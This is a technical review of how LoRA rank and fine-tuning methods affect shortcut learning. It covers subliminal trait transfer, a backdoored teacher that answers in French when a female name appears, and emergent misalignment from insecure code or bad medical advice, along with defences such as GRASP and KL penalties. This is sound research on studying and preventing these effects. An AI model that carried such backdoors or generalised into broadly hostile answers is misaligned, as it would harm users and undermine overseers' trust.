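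In this network, transfer rose with rank, peaked between ranks 8 and 64, and then weakened. Classifying ten digits seems to need an update of about rank 10, which a rank-1 student can't represent. One experiment tested this by limiting the rank of the teacher's own update. The student's accuracy stopped rising once its rank was near the teacher's. With a rank-1 teacher, low-rank students did equally well and high-rank ones did worse, as in the language models. So rank itself can produce an inverted U when the trait needs several directions, even though the inverted U for cats came from the learning rate.

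Results on more complicated traits in language models partly agree. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained on its predictions for number lists picked up this backdoor best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. Students of another teacher, which had learned to count letters, acquired that skill about equally at ranks 1 to 128 and about half as much under full fine-tuning. Each experiment had only one teacher, and the backdoored teacher was itself a rank-8 adapter, so the best rank for its students may reflect the teacher's rank rather than the trait's difficulty.

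A strong enough signal can also make rank unimportant. When Feng and colleagues used teachers steered by a trained vector, 10,000 lists were enough for students trained at every rank from 1 to 256 to acquire the preference about equally. Fully fine-tuned students also acquired it, though less strongly for two of the three animals.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model is fine-tuned on data that are visibly or secretly bad within a narrow area, and it becomes bad in general. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the training data look harmless. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time when asked questions unrelated to code. Later researchers got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports.

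A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, or it could become a generally malicious assistant. Both solutions fit the training examples, which cover only medical questions. The broad solution is a shortcut in the sense that it works on the training distribution and fails outside it, although it involves no separate cue, such as a date in a review.

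A very small update is enough to cause broad misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it consistently in models as small as half a billion weights, using rank-1 adapters in only a few layers. Soligo's group also extracted a direction from a rank-1 adapter for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and used it to steer the original model towards misaligned answers.

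In later work, presented in 2026, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one and is more stable, according to Kaczér and colleagues. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that both fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned on other questions. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

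In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found less misalignment at higher ranks. The share of coherent but misaligned answers to general questions was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and close to zero under full fine-tuning. They suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it draws on a malicious persona that the model already has.

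To test whether the learning rate could explain the trend, Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at a lower and a higher learning rate. Rank 1 produced more misalignment wherever both adapters learned the task. But the rank-64 adapters always reached a lower training loss, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to how far training had gone as well as to rank. The contrast with full fine-tuning is harder to explain by how far training had gone, because full fine-tuning produced almost no misalignment at several learning rates, including one at which its training loss matched LoRA's.

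The result does not generalise far. Each rank was tested in a single run, and misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-weight models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The training data mattered more than rank. After training on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. The harm in bad medical advice is explicit, while the flaws in the insecure code are never pointed out, so rank may matter mainly when the data favour the broad solution only modestly.

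Measured rates of misalignment can also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Drake and Eberstadt paired each insecure-code model with one trained on secure answers to the same coding requests, which helps rule out general effects of training on code.

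### Why a penalty can narrow or broaden learning

Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty to the training loss. KL divergence here measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's. This penalty confined the bad behaviour in their experiments, whereas the penalties in Feng and colleagues' experiments spread the hidden preference, probably because the penalties restrict different things.

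Suppose a layer's input for a medical question is c + m, where c is what all questions have in common and m is specific to medicine. Let c and m be perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. In a rank-1 update, a single row of weights, a, turns the input into one number, which sets how strongly the layer pushes towards bad advice. Training requires this number to be 1 for medical questions.

The smallest row that achieves this points along c + m and has length 1/√10, or about 0.32. On a question about something else, which contains c but not m, it gives a push of 0.9, so the bad behaviour spreads almost completely. A row that gives no push on other questions must respond only to m, which requires a length of 1. This narrow solution therefore needs weights about three times as large, even though both solutions have rank 1.

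In this example, a penalty on the size of the weights favours the broad solution, while a penalty on changes to the model's answers to non-medical questions favours the narrow one. Penalising changes to its answers to medical questions instead weakens the bad behaviour everywhere, including where the model was trained to show it.

The defences that Kaczér and colleagues tested fit this pattern. A KL penalty computed on the training data stopped the broad misalignment, but it also blocked the narrow kind and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task. They also tried mixing in good answers to ordinary questions, choosing answers to which misaligned models gave much lower probability than an aligned model did. This prevented most of the broad misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. Those examples restrict what the model does outside the narrow area, as a penalty on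 non-medical answers would. Kaczér and colleagues also note that when the KL penalty produces a narrow solution, a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment spread again.

The same reasoning applies to the number lists. A shift towards cats is a small change that affects nearly every input, and a weight penalty doesn't discourage it. DPO's β restricts the model's outputs, but only on the answer pairs in the training data, which weren't chosen to test whether the student loves owls. The example also suggests why prompts mattered so much in Nief and colleagues' results. If the system prompt makes up much of what training and test inputs have in common, changing it removes much of c.

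Full fine-tuning doesn't follow the example as closely. Drake and Eberstadt penalised distance from the original weights while fully fine-tuning on insecure code, and broad misalignment did not appear. In phantom transfer, similar penalties raised a fully fine-tuned model's rate for Catholicism only from 14% to about 20%, while a rank-256 adapter with a penalty reached the level of a low-rank one. So keeping the weights close to their original values doesn't make full fine-tuning behave like LoRA, and they conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its size.

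Applying both kinds of penalty to both problems would test the explanation. If it is right, a KL penalty computed on ordinary questions about animals should stop the preference from spreading in subliminal learning, while the student still learns to continue the lists. When the training data is bad medical advice, a weight penalty on a high-rank adapter should leave the misalignment broad.

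## Is the shortcut the largest direction in the update?

If a model learns the shortcut before the task during low-rank fine-tuning, the shortcut should be the strongest singular direction in the update. Blocking that direction during training should then remove the shortcut but keep most of what the model learns about the task, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues based a method on this idea, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), and it worked well in tests on three datasets. This is evidence that an unwanted trait can dominate a LoRA update, but not that the rank limit is the reason.

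### When the cue must dominate

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the update to a weight matrix as the sum of the gradients from all N training examples. They split each example's gradient into a cue part and a task part. The cue part pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, such as the malicious persona behind a collection of insecure code, and the task part contains everything else. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so the split is itself an assumption. The theorem adds three more:

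- The cue part has the same input direction and output direction in every example, and only its size varies. Call its average size s.
- The task part has an average of total strength t, which divides about evenly among k singular directions, so each has strength t/√k. Individual examples also vary at random around that average.
- The cue is much stronger than the task, and much stronger than the random variation that remains after averaging.

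Let a be the alignment between the update's strongest direction and the cue. It is the product of two cosines, one for the output directions and one for the input directions, so 1 means a perfect match. Theorem 1 gives

a ≥ 1 − 2t/(s√k) − (a noise term that shrinks like 1/√N)

Suppose the cue has strength 5 and the task has strength 1 across 16 directions. Without the noise term, the alignment is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9.

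We can illustrate the proof with the same numbers, where each task direction has strength 0.25. Along the cue's own directions, the task can cancel at most 0.25 of the cue, so the update has strength at least 4.75 there. The update's strongest direction must therefore also have strength at least 4.75. The cue contributes 5a to that strength and the task contributes at most 0.25, so 5a + 0.25 ≥ 4.75, which gives a ≥ 0.9.

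With a cue of strength 0.5, the bound falls to zero, so it guarantees no alignment. The bound can also be far below the actual alignment. In the earlier example of ten competing directions, the strong cue was exactly the strongest direction, but the bound guarantees an alignment of only 1/3.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption. If the cue is much stronger than the whole task, it will unsurprisingly supply the strongest direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the pretrained model gives spurious associations low probability. On their account, the task produces moderate gradients because the model can already write some code, while the persona produces large ones because the model gives low probability to a malicious author behind every program. They point out that Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when the same insecure code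 had an educational framing. That experiment shows that the framing affects behaviour, but it did not measure the size of any gradient. The associations should also become less improbable to the model as training goes on, which the theorem does not account for.

LoRA's rank does not appear in the bound. The k in the formula describes the task, and the theorem would also hold for a full update that met the assumptions. A plain sum of gradients describes full fine-tuning by gradient descent better than it describes LoRA, where the gradient for B is the full gradient projected through A, as *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) explains. If A stayed at its random starting values in a rank-16 adapter on a layer with 1,536 inputs, the adapter could still learn the cue's output direction, but the cosine between its input direction and the cue's would be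 only about √(16/1,536), or 0.1. Training A can correct this, but the theorem does not cover training A.

### Blocking the direction

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each adapted matrix, find the strongest output direction u and input direction v of the update. Keep these and discard the adapter.
3. Fine-tune again from the pretrained model on the same data. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

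The number uᵀgv measures how much the gradient would strengthen the link from v to u. For example, if the gradient is a two-by-two matrix and u and v are both (1, 0), the third stage sets its top-left entry to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The model can still learn to respond to v in some other way, or to produce u in response to something else. Under the same assumptions, a second theorem shows that the subtraction removes nearly all of the cue part and at most about 1/√k of the task's strength, where k is the number of task directions. With 16 task directions, that is at most about a quarter.

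GRASP also leaves intact any link between v and u that the pretrained model already had. Earlier methods, such as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), remove a direction from the model's activations, which can hurt task performance if the pretrained model used that direction for something legitimate.

The subtraction is only approximate with Adam-type optimisers, which rescale the gradient afterwards and can restore some of the blocked component. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked this on 196 matrices of one model and found that very little returned. The component along the blocked direction averaged 0.718 of the update's total length after ordinary LoRA and 0.015 after GRASP.

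### Insecure code, medical advice and politics

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using rank-32 adapters. They then collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions and measured emergent misalignment in two ways. One measure left out incoherent answers, while the other kept them and did not filter out code. They measured performance on the insecure-code task itself by how often the model wrote vulnerable code for 1,000 new prompts.

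| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, unfiltered | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
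| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The two CAFT versions differ in how they find the directions to remove. The "labelled direction" method blocks gradients as GRASP does, but finds the direction by comparing the model's internal signals for answers that a judge marked as aligned or misaligned. GRASP uses no labels and did better. No misaligned answers out of 800 is a strong result, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

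The paper reports that GRASP retained 98% of ordinary LoRA's task performance, but this compares three epochs of GRASP with about two of ordinary LoRA. After two epochs, GRASP retained 92%. The untrained model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, so GRASP's gain over that baseline was about 86% of ordinary LoRA's after two epochs and 97% after a third. The extra training is a minor drawback if the misalignment stays away, but it suggests that blocking the direction slowed learning of the task.

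The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one epoch on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. Its answers to medical questions followed the training data's style as closely as ordinary LoRA's did (both scored 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 5).

Two baselines used the same directions but removed them from the model's internal signals. Removing them during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned, with a higher medical score of 2.85. Removing them only when the model was answering reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the medical score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions. GRASP was therefore a good compromise but not the best on every measure. The starting rate of misalignment was also low. If all 800 answers had been usable, the fivefold reduction would be from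 about 22 misaligned answers to four. The paper gives no error bars.

In the third experiment, the unwanted trait came from human-written text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 posts from Reddit forums about personal finance, 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral. They scored 600 continuations of prompts on topics such as immigration and gun control, from 0 for left-leaning to 1 for right-leaning.

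| Method | Political lean | Financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Direction removed from signals during training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Direction removed from signals when answering | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the rightward drift by more than half, from 0.137 to 0.061. It also gave better financial advice than ordinary LoRA, which is the improvement Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report, but every fine-tuned model gave worse advice than the original model, which was also the least right-leaning. A method that merely learned less from the Reddit posts would beat ordinary LoRA on both measures, so this experiment is weak evidence that GRASP separates a cue from a task.

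### What blocking a direction can prove

The insecure-code result is the best evidence that the strongest directions mattered for the unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also argue that these directions cannot have encoded the task, because blocking them would then have destroyed task performance. But GRASP trains the model again after blocking them, so the model can learn the task through other directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues themselves attribute a rise in the labelled method's misalignment, from 0.6% to 3.3% in the second epoch, to the model finding new directions for the persona. Similar relearning could explain why GRASP's task score rose between two and three epochs.

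The paper has no control that blocks the second-strongest direction or a random one, which would help to settle this. It also lacks a run on data without an unwanted trait, such as secure code. That run would show how much blocking the strongest direction impairs learning of the task when that direction holds only the task.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested only one rank per model, 32 for the large model and 16 for the small one, and they did not apply GRASP to full fine-tuning. So we can't tell from these experiments whether the cue takes up more of the update at lower ranks, or more of a LoRA update than of a full one. The closest evidence is Drake and Eberstadt's finding that fine-tuning on insecure code caused less misalignment at higher ranks, but that finding did not involve singular directions.

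### Dominant directions without a shortcut

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that the strongest direction held, on average, 60% of the update's squared strength in the medical models and 63% in the political models. The remaining directions declined gradually in strength. The researchers interpret the strongest direction as one dominant persona and the weaker ones as a varied task.

However, an ordinary task can also produce a dominant change. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for 18 language models on 17 tasks, including text classification and commonsense questions. They split what each adapter adds to a layer's output into a constant part, which is its average over all inputs, and a remainder that depends on the input. The models kept 85% of their accuracy gain from fine-tuning with only the constant part and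 61% without it, although two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%.

Gröger and colleagues also trained only a constant vector for each layer. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% before fine-tuning. So a change that is the same for every example, which GRASP's theory associates with the cue, can be most of what a model needs for a legitimate task. A constant change differs from a singular direction of the update because it also depends on the average input. But the result makes it risky to assume that whatever all the examples share is spurious.

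In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the useful effects of LoRA adapters for mathematics, coding and other tasks were concentrated in a few singular directions, while many others were neutral or harmful. This also challenges the assumption that the task divides evenly among many directions. Rescaling the singular values, about 1,000 numbers, raised accuracy on commonsense questions by up to 4.4 points. Random rescaling occasionally helped too, so these gains do not prove that each direction had the role they assigned to it. Still, if a few directions account for most of the performance on a task, blocking the strongest could substantially reduce that performance.

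The shortcut may also lie outside the strongest direction. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the top singular directions of both LoRA and full updates carried newly learned behaviours. But they monitored the top 20 directions per matrix, and in one backdoored model the twelfth direction revealed the trigger. Sun and Troitskii's result on online comments is harder to reconcile with GRASP. Their model relied less on the shortcut when they kept only the strongest directions of a full update, so at least part of the shortcut must have been in the weaker directions.

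The rank limit does seem to affect how concentrated an update is. Without a rank limit, Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices on behaviours such as answering in French or like a pirate. They measured concentration by stable rank, which is the update's total squared strength divided by that of its strongest direction. The median was about 47, so the strongest direction typically held about 2% of the squared strength. Yet 95% of what the update added to the layers' outputs was a constant push, compared with about 90% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning also moved different inputs in nearly the same direction, about as consistently as LoRA did.

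LoRA updates also tend to be more concentrated than their rank limit requires. Earlier studies showed that the updates' stable rank is well below the chosen rank, as Ma (2026) notes in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*. So the rank limit is probably not the only reason for the concentration.

In Gröger and colleagues' experiments with French and pirate answers, the rank-limited update concentrated the behaviour in far fewer directions than the unlimited one, but both changed the models' behaviour by almost the same amount. We therefore can't infer from this concentration that LoRA relies more on whatever occupies its strongest direction. Concentration may make a cue easier to find and block in a LoRA update without making the model more likely to use it.

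### Separating features inside the adapter

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) tries to keep unwanted features out of the update from the start. It argues that lowering the rank cannot do this, because a lower rank compresses everything that passes through the adapter, whether useful, irrelevant or harmful. Its method, FVAE-LoRA, replaces the matrix A with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them.

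At rank 16, FVAE-LoRA has two small encoders in place of A, and each reduces a layer's input x to 16 numbers, called z₁ and z₂. A decoder has to rebuild x from both sets, but only z₁ contributes to the layer's output, which is

Wx + Bz₁

The task error therefore affects z₁ but not z₂. Another loss term separates the two sets by pulling z₁ toward 0 and z₂ toward 1.5. z₁ is meant to hold the features the task needs, and z₂ whatever else is needed to rebuild the input. After training, the model keeps only the encoder for z₁. Unlike A, this encoder is not a simple matrix, so the user cannot merge the adapter into W and loses one of LoRA's practical advantages.

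This loss doesn't distinguish intended features from shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background helps predict the label in training, so including it in z₁ reduces the task error, as including the bird does. There is a clear reason to expect the method to move features that don't predict the label into z₂, but that reason doesn't apply to spurious cues, which do predict it. Any protection against shortcuts would have to come from a less direct effect, such as the limits on what z₁ can hold.

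The paper compared FVAE-LoRA with plain LoRA on Waterbirds, CelebA and Animals. Animals has 42,000 training images, in which four classes of animal usually appear against typical backgrounds, such as small dogs indoors. Both methods adapted the same image model, ViT-B/16, at rank 16. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across runs.

| Dataset | Worst group, LoRA | Worst group, FVAE-LoRA | Average, LoRA | Average, FVAE-LoRA |
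|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 54.79 ± 8.08 | 62.0 ± 4.83 | 88.20 ± 1.17 | 89.55 ± 0.96 |
| Waterbirds | 75.49 ± 0.9 | 75.85 ± 3.72 | 90.39 ± 0.78 | 90.99 ± 0.51 |
| CelebA | 40.00 ± 3.54 | 43.33 ± 6.68 | 96.09 ± 0.02 | 95.77 ± 0.18 |

FVAE-LoRA had higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper lists three random seeds for its image experiments. Three runs per method would give the 7.2-point gain on Animals a standard error of about 5.4 points, and the 3.3-point gain on CelebA one of about 4.4. If CelebA's worst group was blond men, who make up about 1% of the images, the CelebA gain amounts to roughly seven test images. On Waterbirds, the gain was 0.4 points, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened slightly, from 14.9 to 15.1 points.

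The comparison may also favour FVAE-LoRA, because its extra settings, which plain LoRA lacks, were tuned for robustness in these tests. Even if the gains are real, they are far smaller than those Phan and colleagues got from balanced training, though FVAE-LoRA needs no group labels.

Removing the term that separates z₁ from z₂ lowered average accuracy on six ordinary image datasets from 89.53% to 86.43%. The paper includes no such test on the datasets with spurious cues, so any gain in worst-group accuracy could come from the new encoder or the added regularisation instead of the separation.

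The paper also didn't include full fine-tuning in its tests with spurious cues. It did fully fine-tune ViT-B/16 on the six ordinary datasets, where full fine-tuning averaged 89.38% and LoRA averaged 87.39%. It didn't make the same comparison on Waterbirds, so we can't tell whether LoRA's worst-group accuracy of 75.49% is better or worse than full fine-tuning of that model would achieve.

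## Does forgetting less mean generalising better?

Models fine-tuned with LoRA usually keep more of their old abilities than fully fine-tuned models. People who expect LoRA to reduce shortcut learning often cite this as a reason. They argue that a small update preserves the pretrained model's features, including robust ones learned from far more varied data than the fine-tuning set, so the model should do better on unfamiliar data and rely less on shortcuts. This argument links forgetting to out-of-distribution accuracy, and that accuracy to shortcut reliance, but most studies measure only one of the three.

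### How full fine-tuning distorts features

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from image models and doesn't involve LoRA. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only its last layer, the head. It tested both methods on ten shifts between training and test data. In one, the training images of bears showed black and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown and polar bears. In another, the models were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracies.

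| | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted data | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how full fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained network already computes that sum. It lacks only a head, a single multiplier v that should equal 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing starts at v = 0, raises v to 1 and then gives the correct output for every input.

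Full fine-tuning changes v and the network's weight on x₁ together, and stops once their product is 1. With very small steps, v ends at about 0.79 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.27. The model fits the training data exactly, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. The weight on x₂ never received a gradient, so it stayed at 1 while v adjusted to the changed weight on x₁.

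Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features in directions that the fine-tuning data cover and leaves the other directions alone, so no single head suits both the changed and unchanged features. They prove that this happens in a two-layer linear network, even with early stopping. The distortion arises because the head starts with a poor value, so they recommend linear probing first. In the example, linear probing would set v to 1, and full fine-tuning would then change nothing.

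The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On the animal images, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones. The two-step method moved both about a twentieth as far.

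Linear probing's advantage is also limited. Three of the ten shifts, one from sketches to other kinds of picture and two to unusual versions of ImageNet, account for most of the average gap. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal images and linear probing scored 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better, 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set built to resemble the training data closely.

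Kumar and colleagues see their result as support for methods that train only a small part of a model, but it doesn't transfer directly to LoRA, which changes the features that linear probing freezes. If a user adds a new classification head, LoRA trains the head and the features together, as full fine-tuning does. LoRA also differs from full fine-tuning in how it affects directions that the data don't cover. Full fine-tuning by gradient descent leaves the response to those directions unchanged, but LoRA's first step multiplies the gradient by AᵀA, which randomly mixes covered directions with uncovered ones.

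But a language model fine-tuned to write its answer as text keeps its pretrained output layer, so it has no untrained head to cause the distortion. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether LoRA or full fine-tuning will do better on shifted data.

### Distortion and a planted cue

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested whether preserving features also reduces reliance on a cue. They joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit, so that birds, for example, usually came with a 2. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on photographs from a different collection, once with matching digits and once with random ones.

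| Accuracy with matching digits → with random digits | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1% → 60.2% | 99.3% → 36.3% | 97.9% → 27.0% |
| Linear probing | 91.6% → 79.1% | 93.9% → 78.6% | 95.1% → 77.0% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 97.9% → 84.2% | 94.8% → 78.1% | 95.9% → 75.5% |

This is the most direct evidence that keeping pretrained features can protect a model from a shortcut. When the digit always matched in training, random digits lowered the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy by 71 points and the linear probe's by 18. Preserving the features still allowed the model to learn the task, since the two-step method had the best accuracy with random digits at the 95% level. At the two higher levels, however, the full fine-tuning step made the model rely slightly more on the digits than linear probing alone did.

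The pretrained network probably had much better features for objects than for handwritten digits, which would make the digits hard for a linear probe to use. Freezing the features offers less protection when the network already represents the cue well. CLIP did badly on its worst group in Waterbirds even before fine-tuning. When some images lacked coloured patches, a linear probe on CLIP relied on the patches about as much as LoRA did.

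Trivedi and colleagues also found cases where features needed to change. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both shifted versions of CIFAR-10 without digits, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found that it did worse on one of them. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement. Neither study tested LoRA, which changes the features more than linear probing does but in fewer directions than full fine-tuning, so it could rely on the digits more than both methods, less than both, or somewhere in between.

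### How much LoRA learns and forgets

The main evidence that LoRA forgets less comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. They trained it either on questions with answers or, in continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of unlabelled text. They applied adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 to all the layers and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured learning with programming or school mathematics problems, and retention with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

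| Training data | Learning, LoRA rank 256 | Learning, full fine-tuning | Retention, LoRA | Retention, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Maths, questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

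The learning scores are each method's best, while the retention scores mostly come from late in training, so the two don't always measure the same model. LoRA clearly retained more than full fine-tuning after training on code, but rank-256 LoRA forgot almost as much after training on mathematics.

LoRA forgot less partly because it learned less. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so a user could choose the rank to balance the two. But at rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the code questions and still forgot less. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

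Biderman and colleagues also examined the full fine-tuning updates from continued pretraining on code. Capturing 90% of an update's squared strength took 10 to 100 times as many singular directions as a typical LoRA rank. The number was already that high at the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and grew with more training. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-weight model trained to follow multi-step procedures. The 128 strongest directions of its full fine-tuning updates held only 42.5% of the squared strength.

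These counts show that LoRA can't copy what full fine-tuning does to the weights, but not that a task needs so many directions. Biderman and colleagues got a similar spread of singular values by adding weak random noise to a weight matrix, and they note that good low-rank solutions may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them. In the study of procedures, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, but its score on travel tasks fell as the rank rose, from 3.69 to 3.10 according to one judge, which a shortage of directions can't explain. We also can't tell from a count whether the extra directions hold useful features, shortcut cues or noise.

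### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the task equally well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with both methods on six classification tasks to about the same accuracy, and LoRA still had the lower loss on text like RoBERTa's pretraining data. They also found a pattern in the weights that predicts when LoRA will forget more.

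Their method looks at the singular directions of the whole fine-tuned weight matrix, unlike studies that look only at the update:

1. Find the singular directions of the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each one with every output direction of the pretrained matrix. If even its best match has a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, count it as an intruder dimension.

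Suppose the strongest directions of a pretrained matrix have singular values around 10. A rank-1 update of strength 12 in an unrelated direction would become the strongest direction of the new matrix and count as an intruder. If full fine-tuning spread the same squared strength evenly over 400 directions, each would have a strength of only 0.6, and the original strong directions would shift slightly but stay recognisable.

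LoRA produced intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, however, even high-rank adapters had intruder dimensions and forgot more, with about the same task accuracy. Higher learning rates also produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

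Training two matrices whose product forms the update also seems to contribute to strong intruders. Freezing A at values that treated its directions equally and training only B sharply reduced their number. This fits the earlier theory that training a product of two matrices favours the strongest directions.

The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. The table shows some of the results. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on pretraining text caused by fine-tuning.

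| Model and task | LoRA rank | Strength kept | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, matching questions | 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 10% | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | 90% | 0.0% | −10.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting, so the reduction in forgetting came specifically from weakening the intruder directions. This is good evidence that these directions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. However, the low-rank models lost a lot of accuracy when little of the intruder remained, so at low ranks these directions also contribute to task performance, though they appear to be stronger than necessary for it.

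LoRA's advantage disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions to the weights. The researchers suggest keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them.

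Shuttleworth and colleagues describe models with fewer intruders as generalising better out of distribution, but they measured loss on pretraining text and accuracy on other tasks, which this report counts as forgetting. An intruder could encode a shortcut, a legitimate part of the task or both. A simple test would be to measure their MNLI models' accuracy on HANS before and after weakening the intruders. If the intruders encode a reliance on shared words, accuracy should rise on the pairs where that cue gives the wrong answer.

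### Protecting the strongest pretrained directions

If changes to a model's main directions cause forgetting, a penalty on those changes should reduce it without any limit on rank. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this idea with full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, it finds the k strongest input and output directions of the pretrained weights and adds
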